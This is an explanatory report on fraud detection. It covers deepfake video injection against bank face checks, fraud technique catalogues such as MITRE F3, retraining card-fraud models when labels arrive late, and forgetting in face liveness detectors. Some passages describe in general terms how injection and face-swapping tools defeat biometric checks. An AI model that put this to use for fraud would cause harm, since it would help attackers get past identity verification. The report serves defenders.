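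Clustering, too, can miss fraud and flag legitimate users. If an alarm requires three linked sessions, the first two go through. A charity that helps refugees open bank accounts on one tablet will look like a fraud ring. Attackers also know that defenders search for similarities. In another case from Anthropic's report, a studio that ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps gave each one different internal names so that platforms' checks would not link them. Fingerprint, which sells device identification, compares this to fraudsters who disguise their devices but keep using the same servers.

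### What victims can report

Victims' reports reveal attacks that the other methods tend to miss because the detector accepted them and no analyst questioned them. For example, someone complains about a demand to repay a loan they never took out, and the bank finds that an impostor passed the face check months earlier.

A complaint shows that fraud happened, but rarely how. The victim of a false account opening wasn't present at the identity check and can't describe the video. Even people who dealt with the fraudster directly may not know how it was done. Biometric Update cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 noticed a deepfake or other use of AI, though the true share may be higher, according to the survey. The people sent through a real identity check by the fraudster Anthropic described had little reason to report anything, because the check seemed to them to have worked.

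### What 17 face-swapping tools revealed

iProov evidently learned about the iPhone tool partly by monitoring the places where criminals buy tools, since it repeated what the sellers claimed.

The World Economic Forum's study is the fullest public example of such monitoring. Besides the eight camera injection tools, it covered 17 face-swapping tools. Only five offered genuine real-time swapping, and three of those could also send the result through a virtual camera or something similar. Six preserved subtle expressions well, and two had improved methods for poor lighting, mainly for still or prerecorded pictures. The researchers rated as most dangerous the few tools that combined real-time output, convincing movement and a way to feed that output into the face check.

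These findings come entirely from the tools' documentation and websites, as the researchers acknowledge. A seller may exaggerate, and a free hobby program may work better than its web page suggests. The World Economic Forum nevertheless concludes from its evaluation of 25 tools that even moderate-quality swaps, combined with injection, can deceive certain biometric systems. Documentation can't show this, and although the study mentions "aggregated testing" of the injection tools, it gives no success rates against individual face checks.

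Its observations about those eight tools are more useful to a defender. The tools ranged from free to $3,000, and half needed a phone with its restrictions removed. Most had trouble syncing the video with unpredictable prompts. The tools sometimes got past checks in a web browser but generally failed against modern apps that verify their own integrity and issue random challenges. An operator can use these findings to write a test plan that starts with the browser version.

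Market monitoring misses tools that nobody advertises or that are advertised for another purpose. Group-IB, a security company, collected more than 300 posts that mentioned terms such as "deepfake" and "KYC" (know your customer, the identity checks that banks must perform) between 2022 and September 2025, according to Biometric Update. About 11 of the World Economic Forum's 17 face-swapping tools were entertainment and social media products, whose makers had no reason to mention KYC. The markets have also become harder to watch. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) describes research by the security company Rapid7, which found that buyers had moved to small specialist shops and private channels after police closed large marketplaces.

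### How MITRE decides what counts as a technique

Once somebody has found an attack, others need a name for it. In April 2026, MITRE (2026) released the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), a free catalogue of how criminals use computers and phones to commit fraud. Banks including Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds helped develop it. MITRE modelled F3 on ATT&CK, its older, widely used catalogue of computer intrusions.

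F3 sorts behaviour into tactics (the criminal's goals) and techniques (the ways of reaching them), and some techniques have sub-techniques. The seven tactics are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defense evasion, positioning, execution and monetization. ATT&CK lacks positioning and monetization. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that a fraud succeeds only if the criminal moves and extracts value, so a catalogue that concentrates on gaining access leaves out much of the crime.

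*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for techniques. The institution must be able to see a technique's effects during the fraud, and the incident must include at least one digital method. A technique must describe what the criminal does, not the tool used. Variations on the same behaviour must be sub-techniques of one technique.

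When analysts find a behaviour that seems new, they can add a technique, add a sub-technique, or widen an existing entry. They consider how closely it resembles existing entries, whether it fits under one, and whether users would describe it or defend against it differently. If neither the method nor the defence is really different, the behaviour belongs in an existing entry.

Under these rules, replacing the camera's video can be a technique, but iProov's tool can't. The iPhone version might deserve a sub-technique, because a defender would check for a jailbroken phone instead of a virtual webcam on a computer. A second iPhone tool that worked the same way would probably get no entry of its own, however many detectors it defeated, because novelty in F3 depends on behaviour. An operator also needs to know which tools get past its detectors.

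The first condition creates a different gap by keeping techniques that nobody has noticed out of the catalogue, since F3 draws on incidents that institutions have observed.

### One fraudulent account opening, step by step

The table maps an invented case onto the seven tactics. "Create Fake Materials" and its sub-technique "Fake Documents" are names from F3, and the table describes the other steps in ordinary words. The last column shows who might notice.

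| F3 tactic | What the fraudster does | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Looks for a bank that opens accounts remotely and a person to impersonate | Usually nobody |
| Resource development | Forges an identity card (Create Fake Materials: Fake Documents) and obtains face-swapping software | Investigators who watch the markets |
| Initial access | Applies in the victim's name and passes the face check with injected video | The face-check vendor |
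| Defense evasion | Hides the real device and location | The device checks |
| Positioning | Changes the contact details and raises the transfer limit | The bank's account team |
| Execution | Takes out a loan and orders a transfer | The payment-fraud model |
| Monetization | Moves the money through other accounts and withdraws it | The receiving banks |

Bergeron and colleagues warn that tactics aren't the same as phases, and a real case doesn't divide as neatly as the table. The injected video, for example, both gains access and evades detection. F3 lets analysts list one technique under several tactics for this reason.

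The right tactic also depends on who is describing the crime. The certificate issuer in Murcia would classify a false certificate as the fraudster gaining access, while a bank that later accepted a contract signed with it would classify it as a resource the fraudster had prepared in advance. If both file reports, somebody still has to realise that the two entries concern the same event.

The best argument for F3 is that no one in the last column sees the whole fraud. The face-check vendor may never learn about the loan, and the team that investigates the loan may not know that the video was suspicious. In Trifiletti's *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language*, Dan Stiving of JPMorganChase says that teams can use F3 to map what they know about a trend and identify what they don't. In the invented case, the loan investigators would see a blank beside "initial access" and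 know to ask for the face-check records.

### ATLAS and the selfie-fraud taxonomy

Two other catalogues, ATLAS and F3, describe the same attack more narrowly. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains iProov's case study and an older one about two people in China who replaced a phone's camera feed to pass a tax system's face check. In 2026, MITRE added techniques, defences, more case studies and a way to filter techniques by maturity to ATLAS. It suits engineers who want to know how someone can fool a model, while F3 suits a bank that wants to trace the money afterwards.

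Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy of selfie fraud in September 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond 'deepfake'* that they wanted to give the industry a common language. The taxonomy divides the fraud into four stages and distinguishes presentation, injection and manipulation, which the word "deepfake" does not separate. For someone who labels suspicious selfies, it is more practical than F3, which has to cover everything from forged websites to money laundering.

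The Murcia case shows how much the choice of catalogue matters. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, files the case under digital security and content generation, and under harm to rights, property and reputation. Those labels may help a policymaker compare types of harm, but an analyst can't use them to find every case of live face-swapping in a video call. The entry, whose text is marked as AI-generated, also refers to financial harm that had already occurred, although police hadn't said whether any attempt succeeded.

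Several common languages for describing fraud exist. F3 draws on four earlier frameworks, from the financial industry's information-sharing body FS-ISAC, the US National Retail Federation, Group-IB and Stripe. *FIST* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, proposes another, also inspired by ATT&CK. A bank that receives reports using several of these frameworks needs someone to translate between them.

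### What a shared name is good for

Shared names make it possible to count attacks, provided everyone uses the same definitions. Biometric Update's *Persona sees ‘fraud slop’ pale next to simple presentation attacks* put injection attacks at 10.3% of Persona's failed selfies, but that figure leaves out injections with AI content, a quarter of the total. Definitions can also change. F3 gives a technique a new major version number when its scope changes, so analysts know to check before comparing counts from before and after the change.

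Names also help institutions share what they have learned without exchanging customers' faces. One bank can tell another that a fraudster injected video on a jailbroken iPhone, then raised the transfer limit within an hour. MITRE publishes F3 in STIX, a standard format for threat information, so software can exchange such descriptions too. The World Economic Forum recommends consistent case labels for this purpose, and advises fraud teams to send verified outcomes back to vendors. Sending back these outcomes would fill the gap in iProov's process described earlier. The study also supports sharing intelligence about tools with governments and other companies, as long as the sharing is proportionate, serves a specific purpose and fits the exemptions in privacy law.

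A third use is checking coverage. An operator lists the known techniques, notes when it last tested its defences against each one, and looks for any it has not tested. A broad name can hide a gap, because a vendor that has tested one virtual camera on a Windows laptop can tick "injection attack" without ever trying an iPhone. For each tick, the operator should record the device, the tool and the measured acceptance rate.

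Recognising and naming a technique does not produce a working detector. When Cunningham and colleagues launched F3, they still planned to add data sources for detecting each technique and measures for countering it. Even a complete entry would only describe the technique, whereas a model learns from examples. One well-documented incident is enough to name a technique but provides far too few examples to train a model.

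The Persona and Buffalo taxonomy comes with more than 3,800 examples, but they are synthetic or recreated. This avoids exposing real victims and makes the examples good for teaching human reviewers what each category looks like. But a detector trained on them might learn the habits of the people who recreated the attacks, such as their lighting or choice of software, and miss real attacks.

A vendor that read iProov's announcement in September 2025 still had to obtain the tool or build a safe imitation, run it against its own face check, and record enough attacks with different faces and phones to retrain its model. It also needed genuine sessions from the same types of iPhone. Without them, the retrained model could learn to treat an older iPhone as a sign of fraud and start rejecting honest people who own one.

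## Retraining card-fraud models when the labels arrive late

A bank handles hundreds of thousands of card payments a day, but for weeks it doesn't know which recent ones were fraudulent. Label delay is the time between when the bank decides on a payment and when it learns whether that decision was correct. Until it learns this, the bank can't use the payment to train its next fraud model.

### Who labels a payment, and when

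The earliest labels come from investigators' phone calls to cardholders. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, studied label delay with the payment company Worldline. Their records of European cards from late 2013 and early 2014 averaged 160,000 payments a day, about 304 of them fraudulent. They assumed investigators could check 100 alerts a day.

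Most other frauds surface later, as disputes. After a set period, the bank treats every undisputed payment as genuine. If a cardholder overlooks a small fraudulent charge, that charge enters the training data labelled as genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues set the period at seven days, far short of the usual 120-day limit for disputes.

The early labels are also a biased sample, because investigators see only the payments that the model scored highest. The team tried to correct this in a follow-up with more than 75 million payments, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. A common correction gives each training example a weight:

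*w* = P(*s* = 1) / P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*)

*s* = 1 means that investigators checked the payment, *x* is the payment's data and *y* is its label. If investigators check 100 of 160,000 payments, the numerator is 1/1,600. A risky kind of payment that they check half the time gets a weight of 1/800, and a harmless-looking kind that they check one time in 16,000 gets a weight of 10.

The weighting made the alerts less accurate because it reduced the influence of the payments most likely to be fraud. It worked in a control experiment where the early labels came from randomly chosen payments of more than €500, so the method itself was sound but unsuited to labels that investigators collect by checking the highest-scoring payments.

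Checking random payments would avoid the bias, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore such requests, because each random check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. Random checks would also find little fraud. If a new type of fraud accounts for 200 of the 160,000 daily payments, 100 random checks a day would find about one case every eight days.

### Payments that never get a label

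A blocked payment can't lead to a dispute, so the company never learns whether it stopped a thief or a customer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way.

Blocked payments cause trouble in retraining whether the company leaves them out or counts them all as fraud. If it leaves them out, the training data lack the most obvious frauds, and the new model may start to accept them. If it counts them all as fraud, the new model learns the old one's mistakes. For example, if the old model wrongly refused all payments from one country, the new one would learn to do the same, and there would be no completed payments from that country to show the error.

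The usual remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments a model would block, then wait to see which are fraudulent. Manapat described this approach in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a conference talk about fraud detection at Stripe. Suppose a system would block 1,000 payments a day but lets a random 5% of them through. Weeks later, 30 of those 50 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 50 stands for 20 payments, so the company estimates that 600 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and 400 came from honest customers.

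With only 50 payments, the true number of frauds could easily be anywhere from 460 to 740. After a month the company has 1,500 such payments and a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but it has also let through 900 frauds that it could have stopped. It can reduce these losses by letting through 10% of the borderline payments and only 1% of the most suspicious ones. Each borderline payment let through then counts ten times and each highly suspicious one a hundred times, so the estimate for the most suspicious group becomes less precise.

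Stripe says that its Radar detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of the payments Radar blocks would be legitimate even if it caught every fraud. Disputes alone aren't enough to calculate a rate like the 0.1%, because that requires knowing which blocked payments were legitimate.

### Four ways to schedule the training

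The simplest scheme is a fixed model, which the bank trains once and never updates. With a sliding window, the bank regularly trains a new model on, say, the latest 16 days of labelled payments and discards older ones. An ensemble combines the scores of several models, each trained on a different period, and replaces the oldest model when a new one is ready. Incremental learning adjusts the model slightly after every labelled example.

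Incremental learning is attractive for fraud detection because it can update the model within a minute of an investigator confirming a fraud. In theory it also needs no archive of old payments, but the bank has to keep each payment until its label arrives, so much of the storage saving is lost.

The delay also makes a "recent" window older. If labels take 45 days to arrive, a 16-day window covers payments 45 to 60 days old. The investigators' labels are the only newer information, and the Worldline experiments tested how best to use them.

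### Two models instead of one

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used two sets of card payments, 21.8 million from 2013–14 and 7.6 million from later in 2014. Each day, their program trained random forests (groups of 100 decision trees that vote on each payment) and raised 100 alerts. It had 700 examples labeled by investigators from the last seven days and complete labels for the 16 days before that.

The researchers compared two designs. The obvious one trains a single model on all these labels. The other trains one model on the investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then averages their scores. The table shows how many of every 100 alerts were real frauds with each design.

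| Labels used for training | 2013–14 data | Later 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 69.7 | 65.7 |

A model trained on 700 recent examples beat one trained on about 2.5 million older ones. When the two sets were pooled, the older examples outweighed the 700 recent ones. Ensembles showed the same pattern. They found 55.5 frauds per 100 alerts when the model trained on investigators' labels counted as one of 17 members, and 68.3 when it had half the weight.

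Part of the advantage may be self-reinforcing. Each model raised its own alerts and then learned from the labels investigators gave them, so a model that found more frauds also had more frauds to learn from. Real systems work this way too, but it means the experiment didn't compare the designs on identical data.

The measure also makes all the designs look better than they are, since it excludes frauds outside the 100 alerts. On an average day in the 2013–14 data, 70 correct alerts amounted to less than a quarter of the frauds. In the follow-up study, the model trained only on investigators' labels was by far the worst at ranking all payments from safe to risky. Those labels help a bank choose its next 100 phone calls, but a company that must accept or refuse every payment needs the late labels much more.

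To test the response to sudden change, the researchers joined months from different times of year. When they put September 2014 directly after October 2013, the pooled model fell from 75.8 frauds per 100 alerts to 39.1, and the pair of models fell from 78.8 to 59.4. In another test, every design did better after the join. The number of frauds changes from day to day, and 100 alerts will contain more of them when there are more to find. A bank that judges its model by alert accuracy alone could therefore mistake a rise in fraud for an improvement in the model.

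When the follow-up repeated the test with ten joined streams, the accuracy of the alerts, counted by card, fell by an average of 7.7% for the pair of models and 12.5% for a model that used only late labels. The follow-up also tested a model that would be impossible in practice, because it was given the true label of every payment up to the current day. This model beat one trained on a similar number of days from a week earlier, so even a seven-day delay reduces accuracy.

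### When retraining did worse than doing nothing

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning in Delayed Label* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) compared the four schemes on bank transfers. When a customer adds a new payee's account number, the model has to predict whether anyone will use that account for fraud in the next 30 days. The bank identifies most fraudulent accounts within a few days, and labels an account genuine if it has found no fraud after 30. The data covered about 6.5 million new payees from September 2021 to August 2022, fewer than one in 1,000 of them fraudulent.

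The researchers trained starting models on the autumn data and tested them on data from January to August. They scored each model by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model finds most frauds and raises few false alarms. A perfect model would score 100, and random guessing would score about 0.1 on these data. Every model in the table except the incremental one uses XGBoost, a widely used method that builds many small decision trees in sequence.

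| Scheme | Eight-month average | March | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental (best of those tested) | 14.23 | 22.73 | 19.87 |
| Retrained monthly on the latest month | 19.15 | 24.96 | 18.60 |
| Fixed | 19.92 | 33.76 | 22.55 |
| Ensemble of the last three monthly models | 20.73 | 24.49 | 23.78 |
| Retrained monthly on the latest three months | 23.41 | 32.04 | 28.92 |

On average, the fixed model, trained on three months of data, beat one retrained every month on only the latest month of data. The researchers attribute this to the number of frauds in the training data, which was at most about 540 for a single month. Retraining on three months of data gave the best average and beat retraining on one month in each of the seven months in which the two differed.

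The fixed model's lead over monthly retraining is less secure because it depends on the March result. Without that month, the fixed model averages 17.9 and the retrained one 18.3. Amekoe and colleagues suggest that an old type of fraud returned in March, which would explain why the model with the oldest training data did best. That possibility deserves banks' attention, although a single month is weak evidence for it.

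The poor result for incremental learning may not be due to the update schedule alone, because the best incremental model was an adaptive random forest and so differed from XGBoost in model type as well. The comparison doesn't prove that learning from every example is a mistake, but a bank choosing between these models would have done much worse with the one that updates fastest.

Automatic drift detection hurt one type of incremental model, a simple decision tree, whose average score fell from 8.80 to 1.95 when a detector was added. Such detectors usually track the overall error rate, which depends almost entirely on genuine payees. Amekoe and colleagues think the detector made the tree forget rare frauds by discarding the branches that recognised them. The detector had helped on artificial data with many examples of both classes.

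### Attempts to learn during the wait

More recent research tries to use payments before their labels arrive. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 incremental classifiers on six artificial data streams and six real ones, including card fraud. One option was to rescore a case still awaiting its label after 100 more labels had updated the model. The other was oversampling, which gives the model extra examples of the rare class, often artificial ones made by blending real cases.

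Rescoring recovered accuracy lost to the delay when the data were drifting, but had no effect when they were stable. Oversampling added a statistically detectable benefit in only one of the configurations with real data. This isn't very surprising, because the artificial frauds it creates are blended from old cases and so resemble old frauds. The methods that performed best on artificial streams were not the best on real ones, which is a good reason to distrust fraud-detection results from simulated data alone.

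If a model gives a card payment a worse score after the bank has approved it, a shop that hasn't yet sent the goods could still act on the new score, and so could an investigator deciding whom to phone next. Amekoe and colleagues had dismissed rescoring as impractical for fraud, though, because a bank can't take back an approval whenever the model changes its score.

A pseudo-label is a model's own guess, which the training program treats as a label until the real one arrives. *DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) generates these guesses from similar cases that already have labels and expresses them as probabilities. A temporary model learns from the guesses, while the main model learns only from true labels. Wang and You report better results than earlier methods, especially under drift.

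Keeping the two models separate is sensible because pseudo-labels are least reliable for new kinds of fraud, when the bank needs them most. If a new fraud resembles ordinary shopping, the nearest labelled payments are genuine, so the fraud is labelled genuine too. Training on that label would make the model more confident in the mistake. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes this "self-poisoning" in malware detection, where an earlier system that labelled its own training data did much worse when tested with realistic proportions of malicious apps.

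Malware research also includes an experiment on training with fewer labels, which has no close equivalent in these fraud studies. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day. They trained detectors on five months of Windows programs and tested them on the next seven. With all the training labels, an existing method scored 0.795 on a combined measure of accuracy over time, where 1 is perfect. With only part of the labels, it scored 0.613, while their new method, SEED, scored 0.810 with labels for a fifth of the training samples.

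For later months, SEED selects the samples least like those it has already processed for analysts to label. Fraud investigators do nearly the opposite when they check the payments the model rates most likely to be fraudulent. If 70% of alerts are correct, diverting ten of 100 daily checks to unfamiliar payments would reduce a bank's confirmed frauds by at most about seven a day, and probably by fewer if it gave up its lowest-ranked alerts. A bank could test on its own records whether the extra information would justify that loss.

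### How much time does faster retraining save?

In the earlier example of a new fraud with 200 payments a day, suppose investigators confirm ten each day, cardholders dispute the other 190 after 45 days, and the model needs 300 examples to recognise the pattern.

- Investigators alone supply 300 examples in 300 / 10 = **30 days**.
- Disputes alone supply them in 45 + 300 / 190 ≈ **46.6 days**, which is during day 47.

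The bank retrains every seven days and tests each new model for a week before using it. The investigators' 300th example arrives on day 30, the next training run is on day 35, and the new model goes live at the end of day 42. By then the fraudsters have attempted 42 × 200 = 8,400 payments. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| | Enough examples | Training run | New model live | Fraudulent payments by then |
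|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 42 | 8,400 |
| Daily retraining | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 37 | 7,400 |
| Investigators confirm 20 a day | Day 15 | Day 21 | Day 28 | 5,600 |
| Investigators confirm none | Day 47 | Day 49 | Day 56 | 11,200 |

Retraining daily instead of weekly saves five days here, and between zero and six in general, depending on which day of the week the last example arrives. Moving from daily to hourly retraining saves at most one more day, or 200 payments. After that, the bank gains more by confirming frauds sooner or shortening the test. Doubling the number of confirmed frauds saves two weeks, even with weekly retraining.

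The last row is the most worrying because the frauds that make retraining most urgent are the ones whose labels arrive last. Investigators confirm a fraud only if something alerts them to it, so a fraud that the current model scores as safe gets no early label.

Real models improve gradually rather than starting to work at the 300th example, and fraudsters rarely make a steady 200 payments a day. A bank also has other options before day 42. For example, after the first few confirmed cases, an investigator who sees what they have in common could write a blocking rule that afternoon.

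### Stripe's one-hour update

Stripe says it has shortened the process far more than the example suggests is possible. According to *How Stripe responded to a wave of card testing attacks*, its engineers sped up the flow of data to Radar so that they could launch an improved model within an hour instead of a day or two. In card testing, criminals try large numbers of stolen card details to find the ones that still work.

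A fraud model can be updated quickly only if its labels arrive quickly, and for card testing they can. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe looks for card tests that succeeded, then combines these with information about new types of attack, analyses of fraud patterns and manual reviews. This produces a set of payments labelled as card testing, which goes straight into training without waiting for cardholders to read their statements. A stolen card used once for an expensive purchase gives no such pattern to analyse.

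For other fraud, Stripe has used fraud reports from card networks and early notices of disputes, both of which can arrive before the formal dispute. An archived page from 2021 also says that Stripe could retrain its models every day. An earlier company announcement published by Finextra, *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, mentioned nightly training and reported that the new models reduced fraud by more than 25% compared with the earlier ones, without more false alarms. The same release added hundreds of new signals and changed the algorithms, so the figure doesn't show the effect of nightly training alone.

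### What a bank can see before the labels arrive

While it waits, a bank can check whether current payments differ from those the model learned from. What this can reveal follows from a basic rule of probability:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) describes which kinds of payment occur, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a payment of a given kind is fraudulent. A bank can observe changes in P(*x*) on the same day, but it needs labels to observe P(*y* | *x*). If thieves start making purchases that look exactly like ordinary ones, payments of that kind become more likely to be fraudulent even though they look the same as before.

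Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a fast check for changes in P(*x*) at American Express. They split data from training, a reference period and the current period into batches. They measure each training batch's distance from a reference batch and from a current batch, then use a paired *t*-test to check whether the average distances differ. In simulations with limited computing time, this detected more changes than methods that compare all the data at once. The check can't show whether a change matters, and a holiday shopping season may set it off.

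Many financial companies use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). It divides payments into groups, for example by score, and compares each group's current share *a* with its earlier share *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) · ln(*a* / *e*)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change, so a rare fraud can go unnoticed even if it changes the inputs. Suppose the 160,000 normal payments in the example fall evenly into ten groups, and all 200 fraudulent payments land in one of them. That group's share rises from 10% to 10.11%, and the PSI is about 0.000014, roughly 14,000 times smaller than the threshold.

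Two recent studies of proxy evidence, meaning indirect signs of a model's performance, inserted much larger changes into real data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) used about 590,000 card transactions and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. Its monitors detected every change that affected the inputs but none that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

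The second study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), found the same limit in 1.37 million loans. Changing only the outcomes did not affect any monitor's reading at all, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The result is still useful evidence against any vendor's claim to detect all drift without labels. Ordinary changes over the 11 years of loans also pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in later periods, so the score could no longer distinguish the inserted changes from ordinary ones.

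Solozobov also proposes a score for how far the available evidence still justifies relying on a model, based on how complete, fresh, reliable and representative that evidence is. After 60 days without outcomes, the score fell to 0.418 when nothing had changed and to 0.242 when the meaning of the inputs had changed. Old test results lose value over time, so the score falls gradually even when nothing changes. But a bank couldn't tell which score applied, because its monitors would look the same in both cases. The study also doesn't establish the score at which a bank should act.

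Other proxies use the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 alerts a 70% chance of being fraud, and such estimates have been accurate in the past, the bank can expect about 70 frauds. If a new type of fraud makes the probabilities wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and will usually make the model look better than it is. Comparing several different models can help because they may disagree about an unfamiliar payment, but they can also all be wrong in the same way.

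These checks work better when the bank applies them to small groups of payments. An extra 200 payments are hard to notice among 160,000, but they would be obvious at a shop that normally takes 50 a day. Investigators could phone 20 of the cardholders that afternoon and have reliable labels by evening. If the thieves make one payment at each of 200 shops, this check will probably miss them too, and the bank will have to wait for customers to complain.

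## Teaching a face liveness detector new attacks without losing the old ones

When a vendor trains its liveness detector on labelled examples of a new attack, the detector usually gets better at stopping that attack but may get worse at stopping attacks it used to catch. Researchers call this loss forgetting. Forgetting matters because attackers keep using old methods, such as the plain presentation attacks that made up most of Persona's counts.

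### Why learning a new attack damages the old skills

A neural network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers called weights, and many of them help detect several kinds of attack. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples include no printed photos, the adjustments don't account for how well the network detects them.

A detector might treat blurred skin texture as a sign of a printed photo. If the vendor then trains it on sharply printed masks and on genuine faces filmed with cheap, blurry cameras, the blurry examples in this new data are all real faces. The detector learns to give blur less weight, and printed photos start to get through.

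*Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary model correctly rejected a printed photo after training on six datasets in turn. After a seventh dataset, of 3D masks, it accepted the same photo as a real face, and it still did so after an eighth, of wax figures. Maps of the image areas that influenced the decision suggest that the model had begun relying on general facial features instead of traces of printing. This is only one photo, but the other results support the same conclusion.

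How much a detector forgets depends on how much the new data differ from the old. In *Rehearsal-Free Domain Continual Face Anti-Spoofing*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy dropped most sharply when a dataset of 3D masks followed three datasets of photos and screen replays. The detector regained some of the lost accuracy when a later dataset resembled an earlier one.

### Four datasets in sequence

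Li and colleagues used nine public datasets. In their main experiment, they trained a model on four of them, one at a time, in this order: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Idiap Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. The model couldn't go back to earlier datasets. All four consist mainly of printed photos and screen replays, so each new dataset changed the cameras, lighting and people more than the types of attack.

Their method, SVLP-IL, starts from CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with text. They compared SVLP-IL with two baselines. Fine-tuning continues training on the newest dataset without protecting old knowledge. Joint training uses all the datasets so far at once, which shows roughly what is possible when no data has to be deleted.

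The table gives the half total error rate (the average of the attack acceptance and false rejection rates) as a percentage. Li and colleagues report results from the second dataset onwards.

| After learning | Method | MSU | CASIA | Idiap | OULU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA | Fine-tuning | 6.07 | 0.00 | | |
| | SVLP-IL | 0.43 | 2.33 | | |
| | Joint training | 0.43 | 0.00 | | |
| Idiap | Fine-tuning | 6.07 | 1.17 | 0.00 | |
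| | SVLP-IL | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.03 | |
| | Joint training | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |
| OULU | Fine-tuning | 9.76 | 2.14 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| | SVLP-IL | 2.38 | 2.14 | 1.28 | 2.59 |
| | Joint training | 2.82 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.12 |

With fine-tuning, the detector learned each new dataset perfectly but lost accuracy on the older ones. With SVLP-IL, it learned the new datasets less well but kept much more of its accuracy on MSU. After training, the average error over all four datasets was 3.2% for fine-tuning, 2.1% for SVLP-IL and 1.0% for joint training.

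Li and colleagues also tested seven other methods designed for learning in sequence. At the end of the sequence, all seven had a higher average error than plain fine-tuning, and the worst reached 15.9%. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that a method marketed as preventing forgetting will work better than plain fine-tuning. The experiment used a single random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

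Forgetting was worse in one of two shorter tests that changed both the attack type and the dataset. A model trained on printed photos in OULU and then fine-tuned on screen replays in another dataset, SiW, had a final error of 14.18% on the printed photos. The error was 0.84% with SVLP-IL and 0.07% with joint training.

### Measuring what a model forgets

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced separate measures for forgetting and for what they call intransigence, a model's inability to learn something new. Forgetting on a task is the best score the model ever had on it before the latest update, minus its score now:

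*f* = (best earlier score) − (final score)

The next table applies this to the four datasets. Each score is 100 minus the error rate. OULU has no entry because the models had only just learned it.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning: best earlier → final | Forgetting | SVLP-IL: best earlier → final | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 93.93 → 90.24 | 3.69 | 99.57 → 97.62 | 1.95 |
| CASIA | 100.00 → 97.86 | 2.14 | 98.83 → 97.86 | 0.97 |
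| Idiap | 100.00 → 98.97 | 1.03 | 98.97 → 98.72 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | **2.29** | | **1.06** |

Both models finished with the same score on CASIA, but fine-tuning had more than twice the forgetting because it had learned CASIA better to begin with. A model that learned nothing would get a perfect forgetting score of zero, so the measure means little without another for how well the model learned the new task. On OULU, SVLP-IL's error was 1.47 points higher than joint training's, and that gap is the trade-off for its stability.

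Some of the loss on MSU comes from fitting one model to four datasets instead of two, rather than from forgetting in the usual sense. Storing old data can't remove that difficulty. Joint training's error on MSU also rose, from 0.43% to 2.82%, even though the MSU images remained available throughout.

The half total error rate also does not show which error grew. A rise from 2% to 6% could mean that the system accepts more attackers or that it refuses more customers, and a vendor would respond differently to each.

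### Replaying stored examples

The most direct way to keep a detector from forgetting old attacks is to save some old examples and mix them into each new round of training. Rostami, Spinoulas and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks*, combined this with automatic discovery of new attacks. They started their detector with genuine faces and one type of attack, then introduced eight more types one at a time. The detector treated images unlike both the known attacks and the known genuine faces as new attacks, and retrained on them along with 100 stored images.

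Across all attack types, the detector's attack acceptance rate fell from 46.1% after the first update to 18.2% after the eighth, but its false rejection rate rose from 10.7% to 17.4%. Rostami and colleagues expected some rise because of forgetting, but another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels were the main cause. When people supplied the correct labels before each update, the final attack acceptance rate was 13.8% and the final false rejection rate was 2.8%. Label delay is therefore a problem for face checks too, because a detector that labels its own training data gradually learns to reject genuine users.

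Wrong labels also explain why storing more images didn't clearly help. With unlimited storage, the detector also kept the images it had mislabeled. After the fourth update, 13.9% of the labels it used for retraining were wrong, compared with 5.7% for the 100-image version.

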